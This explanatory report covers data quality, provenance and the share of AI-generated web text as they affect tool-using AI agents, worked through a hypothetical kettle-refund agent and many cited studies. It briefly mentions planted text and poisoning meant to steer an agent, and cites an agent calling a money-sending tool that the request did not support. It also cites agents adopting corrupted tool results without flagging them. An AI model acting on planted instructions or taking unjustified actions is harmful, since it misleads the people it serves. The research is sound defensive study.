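# Data quality, provenance and privacy in AI agent systems

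## What data does an AI agent depend on?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as search engines, databases and email. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. A chatbot returns an answer for a person to read, while an agent may also pay a refund, change a customer's record or write to a supplier. Each step depends on data: the text used to train the model, the documents and records it reads on the job, and the notes it keeps from earlier jobs. The field of data management has long used two concepts to judge such data. Data quality is how fit data is for a given use. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and how.

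### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of rounds.

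A model's context is everything it receives at one step, including instructions, documents, tool results and stored notes. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a wrong value returned by a tool normally remains in the context in later rounds. Context size is limited, so when a Codex session passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, and Anthropic warns that cutting too much can lose details that turn out to matter later. Accurate data can therefore be incomplete by the time it reaches the model.

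A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to decide refunds. A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness passes the email to the model, which outputs a request for the order. The harness queries the order database and adds the row for one £45 kettle, delivered on 2 May, to the model's context. The model then calls tools to search the company's refund policy, check the manufacturer's web page for a recall, and retrieve its own notes on past cases with the same kettle. Finally, it issues the refund through the payment tool, declines it, or passes the case to a member of staff. The email and everything retrieved are in the model's context, and the only other influence on the decision is what the model learned in training.

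### Who controls each source, and who can fix it

Training data is the hardest of these to inspect or correct. The model's developer chooses it, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that the major developers keep its origins secret. There is also far too much of it for people to check by hand. FineWeb, a single dataset of web text, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Training turns the text into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and these have no links back to the documents. The survey identifies no general way to erase something that a model has wrongly learned. The developer can retrain the model on better data, but the retailer can only put better text in the context. Such text often overrides what the model learned, but so does bad text. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang,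 2026) cites a test called ClashEval, in which models adopted incorrect retrieved content over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time.

Retrieval means searching a collection or the web and placing the results in the context. The retailer's control over this data depends on who wrote the document. It can rewrite its own refund policy, but that may not be enough, because many retrieval systems search an index built earlier from the documents. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a company that updates a policy document but doesn't rebuild the index, so the agent answers confidently from the old version. Agents that open files when they need them avoid this problem. The retailer has fewer options with a web page someone else owns. It can block the page or ask the owner to change it.

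Operational data, the live records that an organisation runs on, is usually the easiest to correct. Staff fix the row and the next lookup returns the new value. But a tool result is only a view of the records, and it can mislead even when every row is correct. In Zhang's running example, a query matches 343 accounts and the tool returns its default first page of 100. An agent that counts the rows will report 100, and even a more capable model could not recover a total that the tool never supplied. An empty result is also ambiguous, since it may mean that nothing happened or that the database does not cover the period. Corrections also fail to reach copies. Later in the same example, engineers fix a data error on 10 March, but an answer saved before the fix turns up in a fraud report. Some tool results come from outside the organisation, such as a courier's tracking data, and the courier has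 to correct those.

Agent memory consists of notes or past cases that the agent stores outside the model and reads again in later tasks. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, lists it with planning and tool use among the typical components of an agent. The organisation owns the storage, but the model writes the contents. Editing a note takes no more effort than editing a database row, but finding out that the note is wrong is difficult, partly because memory systems, as Zhang observes, typically do not distinguish when a fact was true from when the agent learned it. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), surveys of the field agree that looking things up in memory is comparatively well understood, while resolving conflicts between notes, forgetting selectively and updating old knowledge remain the least-solved problems.

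The boundaries are not sharp. A refund policy is an operational record that happens to arrive by retrieval, and a customer's email is a record of the business whose words come from outside it. (Emails and orders are also personal data, which brings in data protection law.) For the refund agent, trouble could start at any of these sources:

- The model may have learned a consumer rule that legislators have since changed.
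- The order database may hold a delivery date that a clerk mistyped.
- The policy search may return last year's document.
- The web page may describe a different kettle.
- The customer's email may contain text meant to steer the agent.
- A note on a past case may present a manager's one-off exception as the normal rule.

### What makes data good or bad

*The Government Data Quality Framework* (UK Government Data Quality Hub, 2020) describes data quality as "fitness for purpose", so the same data can be good for one use and bad for another. In an example from *Meet the data quality dimensions*, a companion article also from the UK government, last quarter's hospital records may work well for planning next year's services but would be useless for allocating beds tonight.

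Researchers break fitness down into dimensions. The classic list comes from Wang and Strong, who in 1996 asked people who used data, rather than database designers, what quality meant to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recounts that the answers yielded fifteen dimensions, including believability and ease of understanding. Later lists only partly overlap with that one, and *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) notes the same of the literature as a whole. Industry mostly uses six dimensions: accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, validity and uniqueness. Relevance, which was on Wang and Strong's list, matters again now that agents search for their own data. The wording of the first four dimensions below is close to that in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which draws on international standards.

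| Dimension | Meaning | A fault in the refund agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value matches the thing it describes | The database gives 2 May as the delivery date, but the kettle came on 12 May |
| Completeness | All the records and values that the use requires are present | The database lacks orders from the retailer's shops |
| Consistency | Values do not contradict one another | The order table lists the kettle as returned, the warehouse table as still with the customer |
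| Timeliness | Data is available when needed and up to date | The search index holds the policy from before a change in the returns period |
| Relevance | The data bears on the question | A search for the refund rules returns the terms for business customers |
| Validity | Values have the right format and fall in the right range | A delivery date reads 31 February |
| Uniqueness | Each real thing has one record | One order appears twice, under two spellings of the customer's name |

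Some of these are much easier to measure than others. Darapaneni and colleagues scored a public dataset of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic. It scored 99.9% for completeness, with six empty cells, and 100% for both validity and uniqueness. They could not score accuracy, because that would require the clinic's own records for the same patients, or consistency, because they had only one file and nothing to compare it with. An automatic check on the retailer's order table would have the same problem with accuracy. It could reject 31 February, but it could not detect that 2 May should be 12 May without information from the courier.

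The standard for judging data changes when an agent retrieves or generates text. Darapaneni and colleagues propose judging a retrieved passage's accuracy by whether it is the passage the query needed, which leaves open whether the passage is true. For generated text they add groundedness, the share of claims in a response that trace to an identifiable source, which has no counterpart in older lists of quality dimensions. A reply to a customer can be fluent, complete and prompt without any source to support it. A vendor's claim of "95% accuracy" for a system that retrieves and then writes therefore means little until the vendor says which accuracy it measured.

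### Where data came from

Darapaneni and colleagues filled the six empty cells in the heart dataset with the most common value in each column, which raised completeness to 100%. The file then held six values that the clinic had never recorded, and only a record of the change could distinguish them from the rest.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) reviews three ways of defining a provenance record, using a made-up travel website as an example. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for every agency that offers a boat tour returns results that include the row "BayTours, 415-1200".

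Where-provenance is the place a value was copied from. For example, BayTours's phone number was copied from the phone column of its row in the agencies table.

Why-provenance is the set of records that justify the row's presence in the answer. BayTours offers boat tours to both Santa Cruz and Monterey, so its agency row and either tour are enough to justify the result. This shows that the answer would still hold if someone deleted the Santa Cruz tour.

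How-provenance describes how the records were combined, using an algebraic expression in which multiplication means "used together" and addition means "or alternatively". With *a* for the agency row and *s* and *m* for the two tours, the BayTours row gets the expression *a·s + a·m*. The algebra also records repeated use, which why-provenance does not. For a different query on the same tables, Cheney and colleagues obtain *a² + a·c*, because one derivation uses the agency row twice and another combines it with a cable-car tour.

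Suppose the refund agent pays £35 for the £45 kettle. The where-provenance of the £35 includes the price column of the order row, which held the £45. Its why-provenance is the order row, the customer's report of the crack and the policy clause on damaged goods. Its how-provenance is the subtraction of a £10 voucher from the £45. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents' actions. It treats a tool call as justified only if evidence in the context supports the choice of tool and the values passed to it. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls the tool that sends money, which nothing in the request supports.

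The analogy with databases is limited, though. A database query follows known rules, so software can work out the provenance of its result exactly. No comparable algebra covers how a language model produces "approve" from an email and a policy clause. An organisation can log the model's context and output, and other methods of recording provenance add to this, but how the model derived one from the other stays largely opaque.

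### A documented falsehood and an undocumented truth

Provenance and quality are separate properties of data. The retailer's database may show which clerk entered the delivery date, at what minute and from which terminal, and the date may still be wrong. Zhang makes the general point that database answers are true of the database and not of the world. The agent's notes may correctly state that a certain batch of kettles has faulty lids, even though they give no date, author or case number.

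Missing provenance can do damage even when the content is true. The publisher's summary of the survey by Cheney and colleagues gives an example from September 2008. A story from 2002, when United Airlines had come close to bankruptcy, resurfaced on Google News without a date. Readers took it for current news, and the airline's share price fell by around 75% within hours. A date would have let them see that the story was six years old. Provenance is mostly a way to check a claim and decide how far to rely on it, but whoever uses the claim still has to do the checking.

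### AI-generated, low-quality and planted material

The same distinction helps with three labels that people often confuse. "AI-generated" describes the origin of text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. "Low-quality" describes fitness for use. "Planted" describes the purpose of whoever put the data there. Planting data to change what a model or agent says or does is called poisoning. Contamination is a broader term for unwanted material, here mainly low-quality AI-generated text, getting into the data that a model learns from or reads.

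AI-written text, low-quality data and planted text can each occur without the others. A model-written summary of a refund policy may be entirely correct. A clerk's mistyped date is low-quality data, but it involves no AI or malice. A planted text can consist of true statements chosen to push the agent towards one outcome. The remedies also differ. Zhang lists defective inputs and deliberate subversion as separate root causes of failure, and pairs the first with validation and the second with limits on what a hostile text can cause. A filter that detects AI writing would do little against either, because it would remove the correct summary but let through the clerk's error and any instruction to the agent that a customer had typed by hand.

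## Why does bad data do more harm when a system acts on it?

A delivery date in the retailer's order table was mistyped as 2 May instead of 12 May. In a monthly report on delivery times, the error shifts an average slightly and doesn't change what anyone does. But when the refund agent handles the customer's claim on 3 June under a 30-day returns policy, it counts 32 days since delivery and refuses the refund, so the same error costs the customer £45.

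### From a wrong value to a wrong action

An agent builds each step on the results of earlier ones. Once the refund agent has counted 32 days, nothing prompts it to ask for a photo of the crack or look for a recall. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of early error. Seven models ran the same tasks twice with simulated tools such as a calendar and a weather service. In one run, software replaced one value in the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The final answer was wrong in 74.5% of the altered runs, compared with 52.4% of the unaltered ones. Even the unaltered runs often failed, partly because most of the models were old and the prompt did not list the parameters each tool expected, so the 22-point difference is more informative than either rate. When every call in the altered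 run went through without an error message, the difference was 44.7 points.

Agents also change the records that later steps read. When the refund agent declines the claim, it sets the order's status to "refused, out of time". A second agent that handles complaints reads this status as a fact and sends the customer a polite refusal. The clerk's error has now spread to two more places, and correcting the delivery date will not reopen the claim. (The same can happen with errors that an agent saves in its own memory.)

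When a system acts on data directly, the person who might have questioned the data's date is no longer there. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe a product whose price rose yesterday from $49.99 to $59.99. A pricing agent uses a copy of the data that still has the old price, so the company loses $10 on every sale. They argue that a sales representative would have remembered the increase and checked. In practice, people are less reliable than that. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) cites automation research in which human operators accepted wrong output because nothing about it looked unusual. But a sales representative might at least remember something that isn't in the database.

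Finally, an agent can repeat one fault across thousands of cases. An agent working from last year's policy mishandles every affected customer, at any hour, whereas a clerk would mishandle only some before a colleague stepped in. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the technology executive Manoj Yerrasani warns that an agent may have made thousands of bad decisions by the time a monitoring alarm goes off.

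### Two sums

Take a task with 20 steps, each of which goes right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps go right is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67%. One task in three fails, although each step looks nearly perfect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to get the number of steps *H* at which the chance of success falls to *s*, given a success rate of *p* per step:

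*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error drops to one half after about 34 steps. At 99%, that takes about 69 steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take with the same chance of success, so a small improvement in data quality can matter a lot in long tasks.

Even a low fault rate can lead to many wrong actions when an agent handles many cases. If 1% of order records contain a fault, and the agent handles 10,000 claims that each depend on one record, it takes about 100 wrong actions. This assumes that every fault changes the decision, which is too pessimistic for minor faults such as a delivery date that is off by a day. But if each claim depends on five records, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, about 490 of the 10,000 claims (4.9%) involve at least one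 fault. The 1% may also be too low. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) cites earlier research in which 47% of newly created records had at least one error serious enough to affect work.

### When errors are not independent

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but agents often share data. Suppose the order records are all correct, but there is a 1% chance that the refund policy is out of date, and all 10,000 claims depend on it. The expected number of wrong actions is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000, whereas independent errors would usually produce between 80 and 120.

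The same applies within a single task. If the 20 steps all depend on one table and succeed or fail together, the chance of a run without errors is 98% rather than 67%. But in the other 2% of runs, every step is wrong and the steps are consistent with one another, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

Independent errors would also be easier to catch, because an agent could check again. To test when this works, Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, took 24 questions about public tables and altered the data that a tool returned to the agent, without any error message. They then gave the agent a fresh attempt. When the tool returned correct data the second time, the agent got 48 out of 48 attempts right (two per question). When the tool returned the same kind of corrupted data again, the agent got none right. Asking the agent to review its first answer, instead of starting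 afresh, produced 47 correct answers out of 48 with correct data and none with corrupted data. Similarly, the refund agent will get 2 May however often it queries the order table, so a useful check needs a source that did not copy the date from there, such as the courier's records.

The basic formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant, but the evidence for this differs by type of model. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. They then edited the conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Models that answered without a reasoning phase, including larger ones, made more mistakes as this share rose. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the measure counts a step as correct if the model adds the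 right number to whatever total it had before, so a model can score well on each step and still end up with a wrong total.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the idea that errors compound independently as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It cites Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that go wrong and rarely recover. A steady 2% error rate per step wouldn't produce this pattern, so the 67% figure is a starting point for thinking about a real agent's risk, not a forecast.

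### Tests with faulty tables and tool results

Several research groups have tested agents on the same tasks with clean and faulty data. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 53 questions about real tables on subjects such as health and education. Experts wrote programs that inserted faults into up to 10% of the rows. The faults were missing values, placeholders such as 9999, extreme values, mixed formats, and contradictions such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts. Each fault made the obvious calculation give a wrong answer, but a careful analyst could still find the right one.

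OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest model in the test, used code it wrote and ran to answer every question about the clean tables correctly. It got 41.1% right when the tables had contradictory rows and 50.9% when they had missing values, even though the prompt had told it to look out for all five kinds of fault. Gu and colleagues did not separately measure whether models noticed a fault, but they saw models run generic routines, such as dropping incomplete rows, without necessarily identifying what was wrong. These models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

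*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on conversational tasks with tools and on search questions. The researchers used a language model to add faults to the tool results or the user's messages while keeping each task solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. These faults were harsher than random ones because the researchers had tuned the process to disrupt a strong reference agent as much as possible. In their reasoning, the models often mistook the noise for important information and built an elaborate argument around it.

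The main experiment by Tao and Yin used much simpler faults. For example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. Checking the size of the number would not catch this error, because the number is right, but the original table is still correct and the agent can look at it. In one common agent framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both solved all 34 numerical tasks when the tool results were clean. With faulty results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68% and GPT-5.4-mini solved 32%.

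The most direct evidence on whether agents notice bad data comes from Kraishan, who ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials a tool failed with an explicit error message. In others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. Kraishan also tried instructing two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result, but this made no measurable difference. Models with a reasoning phase noticed faults less often than their counterparts without one, by 9.3 percentage points.

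A working paper by Besanson tested how stale data affects an agent that decides how much stock to order. The best quantity depended on the unit price, but some prices were out of date, and the text given to the model did not include their age. Four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the much more expensive Fable 5, each placed costly wrong orders in around 60% of the faulty cases, and none flagged the data. They had no way to detect the problem because the prices looked normal and had no dates. In an early pilot, an agent with a less specific prompt mostly ignored the price, so stale prices did it no harm, but its orders were bad anyway. Besanson's later instructions made the agent good at the task, but also made it vulnerable to wrong prices because it now used them to choose quantities.

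| Test | Fault | Model | Result on clean data | Result on faulty data | Did it notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Faulty rows in a table | o4-mini with code | 100% correct | 41–83% correct, depending on the fault | Not measured separately |
| Wang and colleagues | Failed, partial, wrong or misleading tool results | GPT-5.2 | 81% success | 61% success | Not measured separately |
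| Tao and Yin | Wrong figures or labels from a tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% success | 68% success | Adopted the wrong answer without a check or comment in 26% of affected runs |
| Tao and Yin | Wrong figures or labels from a tool | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% success | 32% success | The same, in 79% of affected runs |
| Kraishan | Plausible wrong values from a tool | Six models | 63.3% matched another clean run | 60.4% matched a clean run | In 58.8% of trials |
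| Besanson | Stale price with no date | Claude Fable 5 | Reference order | Costly wrong order in 62% of faulty cases | No explicit warnings |

Kraishan's result looks mild next to the others because wrong values hardly changed how often the agent left the simulated system in the expected state. But the fault only affected what the agent read. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the user receives false information even though the database is unchanged. Task completion suffered far more when a tool disappeared altogether, and only 39.9% of runs ended in the expected state. Wang and colleagues also found that outright tool failures lowered scores the most. Success rates can therefore make silent errors look less serious than they are.

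Scores are also hard to compare across tests because, as *SSCBench* (2026) points out, two runs with the same fault can differ in whether a later tool call reveals the correct value. An agent that recovers may have been careful or just lucky. Most benchmarks use a fixed set of data, which, as *ChurnBench* (2026) notes, cannot produce a stale answer. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that an agent handles changing prices well.

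### Irrelevant, excessive and conflicting context

An agent can do worse even when every document in its context is accurate, as when a search returns the terms for business customers along with the ones the agent needs. Researchers use the term "context rot" for the decline in accuracy as the context grows. Recent measurements suggest that this decline depends more on what the extra text contains than on its length.

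*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tests the effects of text length and competing statements separately, by having five small open models retrieve a fact from a longer text. With neutral filler around the fact, four of the models stayed 97% to 100% accurate at lengths of up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those four did so up to 32,000. When the filler was replaced with competing statements in the same form as the fact, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. By analogy, ten old versions of the returns policy could make the refund agent much less accurate, while ten pages about the history of kettles might have little effect.

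Larger, newer models cope well with irrelevant text on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed the average score of GPT-5.5 by about half a point at most, and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1 points. The paper's main concern is that a stable average can hide individual answers changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Those changes matter when an answer decides a customer's claim. Prompt length also seems to matter less than it did. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 was given abstract puzzles with unrelated puzzles added to the prompt. Its accuracy was 44.2% at about 99,000 tokens and 42.0% at about 790,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

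Extra tool descriptions are another common source of clutter. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), giving models 128 descriptions instead of only the relevant ones lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points with one standard way of calling tools and raised it by 5.5 points with another. The test had only 31 cases per condition, so neither change means much. Training can also help models handle irrelevant material. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut its model's scores by 30% to 40% at first, and by 10% after the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents.

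Agents still struggle with long searches. *AgentGym2* (2026) reports that noisy information lowered search performance by 6.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 7.4% for GPT-5. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), the accuracy of four large open-weight models dropped sharply as their search histories grew, and the models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before they filled their context windows. Difficult questions also take longer to research, so length does not explain the whole drop. Still, prompting the models to keep searching had little effect.

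The gap remains widest when the context contains conflicting information. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested six recent models on questions paired with misleading material. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the answer that matched reality 49.6% of the time and the answer that matched the misleading context 40.4% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the misleading context 81.9% of the time. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at learning from examples in the context but worse at resisting misleading ones. Being good at following context does not help the refund agent choose between two policies, or between the real policy and a page of AI-generated advice that contradicts it.

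### Are most agent failures data failures?

Many people in the industry blame bad data when agents fail. Yerrasani writes in VentureBeat that poor data hygiene is often the main reason agents fail in production. But the post gives no count of failures, and it recommends a system of data rules like the one Yerrasani oversees. In *Use This Checklist to Ensure Your Data Is Ready*, written for the research firm Gartner, Seth and Edjlali (2025) claim that many organisations underestimate the data that agents need, and that this leads to failed projects. Their stated evidence is client enquiries and earlier Gartner research. They also predict that organisations will cancel 40% of agent projects by 2028 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. Bad data could contribute to all three, but they don't list it as a reason.

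Sadalage and Chandrasekaran cite a survey of 505 data and analytics leaders by Drexel University and Precisely, a company that sells data-quality software. Of these leaders, 87% believed that their data was ready for AI, and 43% named data readiness as the biggest barrier to getting value from AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% must have said both things. Perhaps they had different data in mind, or perhaps "ready" is too vague a word to measure. The survey is evidence of what managers believe and worry about, and it may help to predict what they will spend money on. Nobody examined an agent for it, so it can't show why a particular agent gave a customer the wrong refund.

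Independent analyses of failures point to different causes. Kraishan cites work by Cemri and colleagues, who classified failures in systems of several cooperating agents and traced most of them to poor specifications and poor coordination. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) reports that τ-bench's creators attributed most failures on their test, in which agents serve simulated customers, to mistakes in reasoning about the database. A benchmark's database is meant to be correct, so in these cases the agent had good data and used it badly, which is closer to evidence against the industry's view than for it.

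These analyses can't settle the matter either. Researchers who build a tidy database for a test will not find many failures due to untidy data. Benchmarks also have data problems. Gurram checked 945 tasks in one benchmark and found that the stored solution contradicted the question in 360 of them. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) cites error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in the reference answers of two database benchmarks. Some of the "agent failures" in such tests are correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong.

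Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a data failure. If the refund agent reads a wrong date, that is clearly a data failure. But if it reads a correct date from the wrong customer's order, a data software vendor might call that a data failure, while a model developer might call it a reasoning error. The controlled tests show that faulty data can make agents fail at tasks they otherwise complete, so the industry's concern is reasonable. But none of these surveys or benchmarks traced a sample of failures from agents in real use to their causes, which would be necessary to find out whether faulty data explains most failures.

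## How much of the web is AI-generated, and how much of that is poor?

An agent that searches the web will eventually read text that another language model wrote. How common such text is also matters for training, because developers take much of their training text from the web. Estimates range from 10% of pages to nearly half of new articles, mostly because some studies count every page online while others count only new pages or whole websites. The rest of the variation comes from errors made by detectors (programs that judge whether AI wrote a text), which only some studies correct for.

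### What each study counted

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure. It found signs that AI had written or substantially edited 10% of the English web pages it sampled from July 2026. The researchers, at the US research organisation Pew Research Center, took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web about once a month. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 for human writing to 1 for AI writing, and the 10% are the pages that scored at least 0.2.

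Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center cautions in its methodology that they are not a random subset. For example, a blog post or news article is more likely to have a date than a plumber's home page.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied the same archive and got a much higher figure. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, each with at least 500 characters of main text after software removed menus and similar elements. They ran Open Pangram on every page, added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text, and corrected for both detectors' errors. They estimated that 23.6% of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text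 in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Pew put the English share at 10% and Visokay and colleagues put it at 33%, in studies one month apart that used the same archive and the same main detector. The correction explains part of the gap, and the exclusion of pages with little text explains another part. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without text extraction, the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages in the archive. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's result, but 10% lies below it. The detector's set-up may account for some of the remaining gap. On English pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag is a mistake, the detector flagged about 1% in Pew's samples and 4.5% in those of Visokay and colleagues, which suggests that the second set-up flags pages more readily.

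Among new web pages, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of sampled texts by mid-2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses monthly samples for August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. It takes the first saved copy of each page, with one page per host (roughly, per site), and runs the longest English paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial detector. The paper calls these newly published websites, but a new page on an old site could also enter the sample.

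The match between this 35% and Pew's 35% is probably partly luck, because the two figures cover different periods. Pew, which compares them in its methodology, includes everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026, and AI text was much rarer in 2023. The other figure describes a few months of 2025.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, counting a site as AI-dominated if most of its informational prose was machine-written with little human input. The definition excludes sites whose owners write the text and have a model polish it, and in tests the method almost never flagged one. The study judged each site on 15 pages with enough English prose, and only 117,069 of the 1.3 million sampled sites had that many. Of the sites whose earliest sampled page dated from January to July 2026, 20.9% were AI-dominated, compared with 7.3% for the whole sample since 2020.

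| Study | Sample | What counts as AI | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in Common Crawl, July 2026 | A page that AI wrote or substantially edited | Open Pangram, no correction | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The pages in that sample with a date after ChatGPT's release | The same | The same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text, Common Crawl, August 2026 | A page with AI-generated or AI-edited text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with correction | 23.6% |
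| Dolezal and colleagues | One new English page per host, Internet Archive, first half of 2025 | A paragraph that AI wrote or helped to write | Pangram v3, no correction | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with 15 pages of prose, Common Crawl, January to July 2026 | A site with mostly machine-written prose | Binoculars, no correction | 20.9% |

The highest figure is for new English-language articles. Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite, which estimated in May 2026 that nearly half of these are mainly AI-written and found that this share had barely changed since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI-generated share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6. Both findings can be true, because the share of all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

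### What detector errors do to the numbers

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. The pages that a detector flags are therefore a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it got wrong:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

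Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 60% of AI-generated ones, the true AI share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, about 1,525 would be AI-generated, of which the detector would catch 915, and 8,475 would be human-written, of which it would wrongly flag 85. The result depends heavily on how much AI text the detector catches. With 10% of pages still flagged, the true share would be about 10% if the detector caught 90% of AI-generated pages, and about 23% if it caught 40%.

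False positives matter most when AI text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are AI-dominated, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. About one in six flagged sites is therefore human-written. An organisation that uses a detector to block individual pages needs to know this, even if the detector is accurate enough for estimating totals.

Visokay and colleagues estimated false-positive rates from pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text was AI-generated. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because site templates triggered false positives. They estimated sensitivity from collections of text of known origin. Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts in one collection, but only 36% of fully AI-generated texts in other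 languages in another. Their model applies separate error rates to different kinds of page and then combines the results.

Error rates also change as models improve, and this is harder to correct. He and Govindan's method, which relies on Binoculars, detected nearly all the test sites they made in 2025 with Wix's AI site builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the method missed all 67 new sites. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but running it on the full sample would have cost over 300 times as much. He and Govindan therefore present their figures as lower bounds. The share of AI-dominated sites in their data peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and they suspect that the later dip reflects newer models whose text Binoculars cannot detect.

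Visokay and colleagues face the same problem, since nobody knows the true origin of recent web pages. They assume that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of their model that share this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When they let specificity drift continuously in a small pilot, the estimate at the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%. Their published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore depends on the one-shift assumption and understates the real uncertainty.

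The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Pew, Visokay and colleagues, and Dolezal and colleagues all rely mainly on detectors from one company, Pangram. A weakness in those detectors would affect all three. Pangram gave two of the teams free credits or a grant, and both teams state that it had no say in their research.

### Where the text is, and what a searching agent meets

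AI-generated text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. In the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The figure was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers accounted for almost four-fifths of the total increase in AI text since late 2021.

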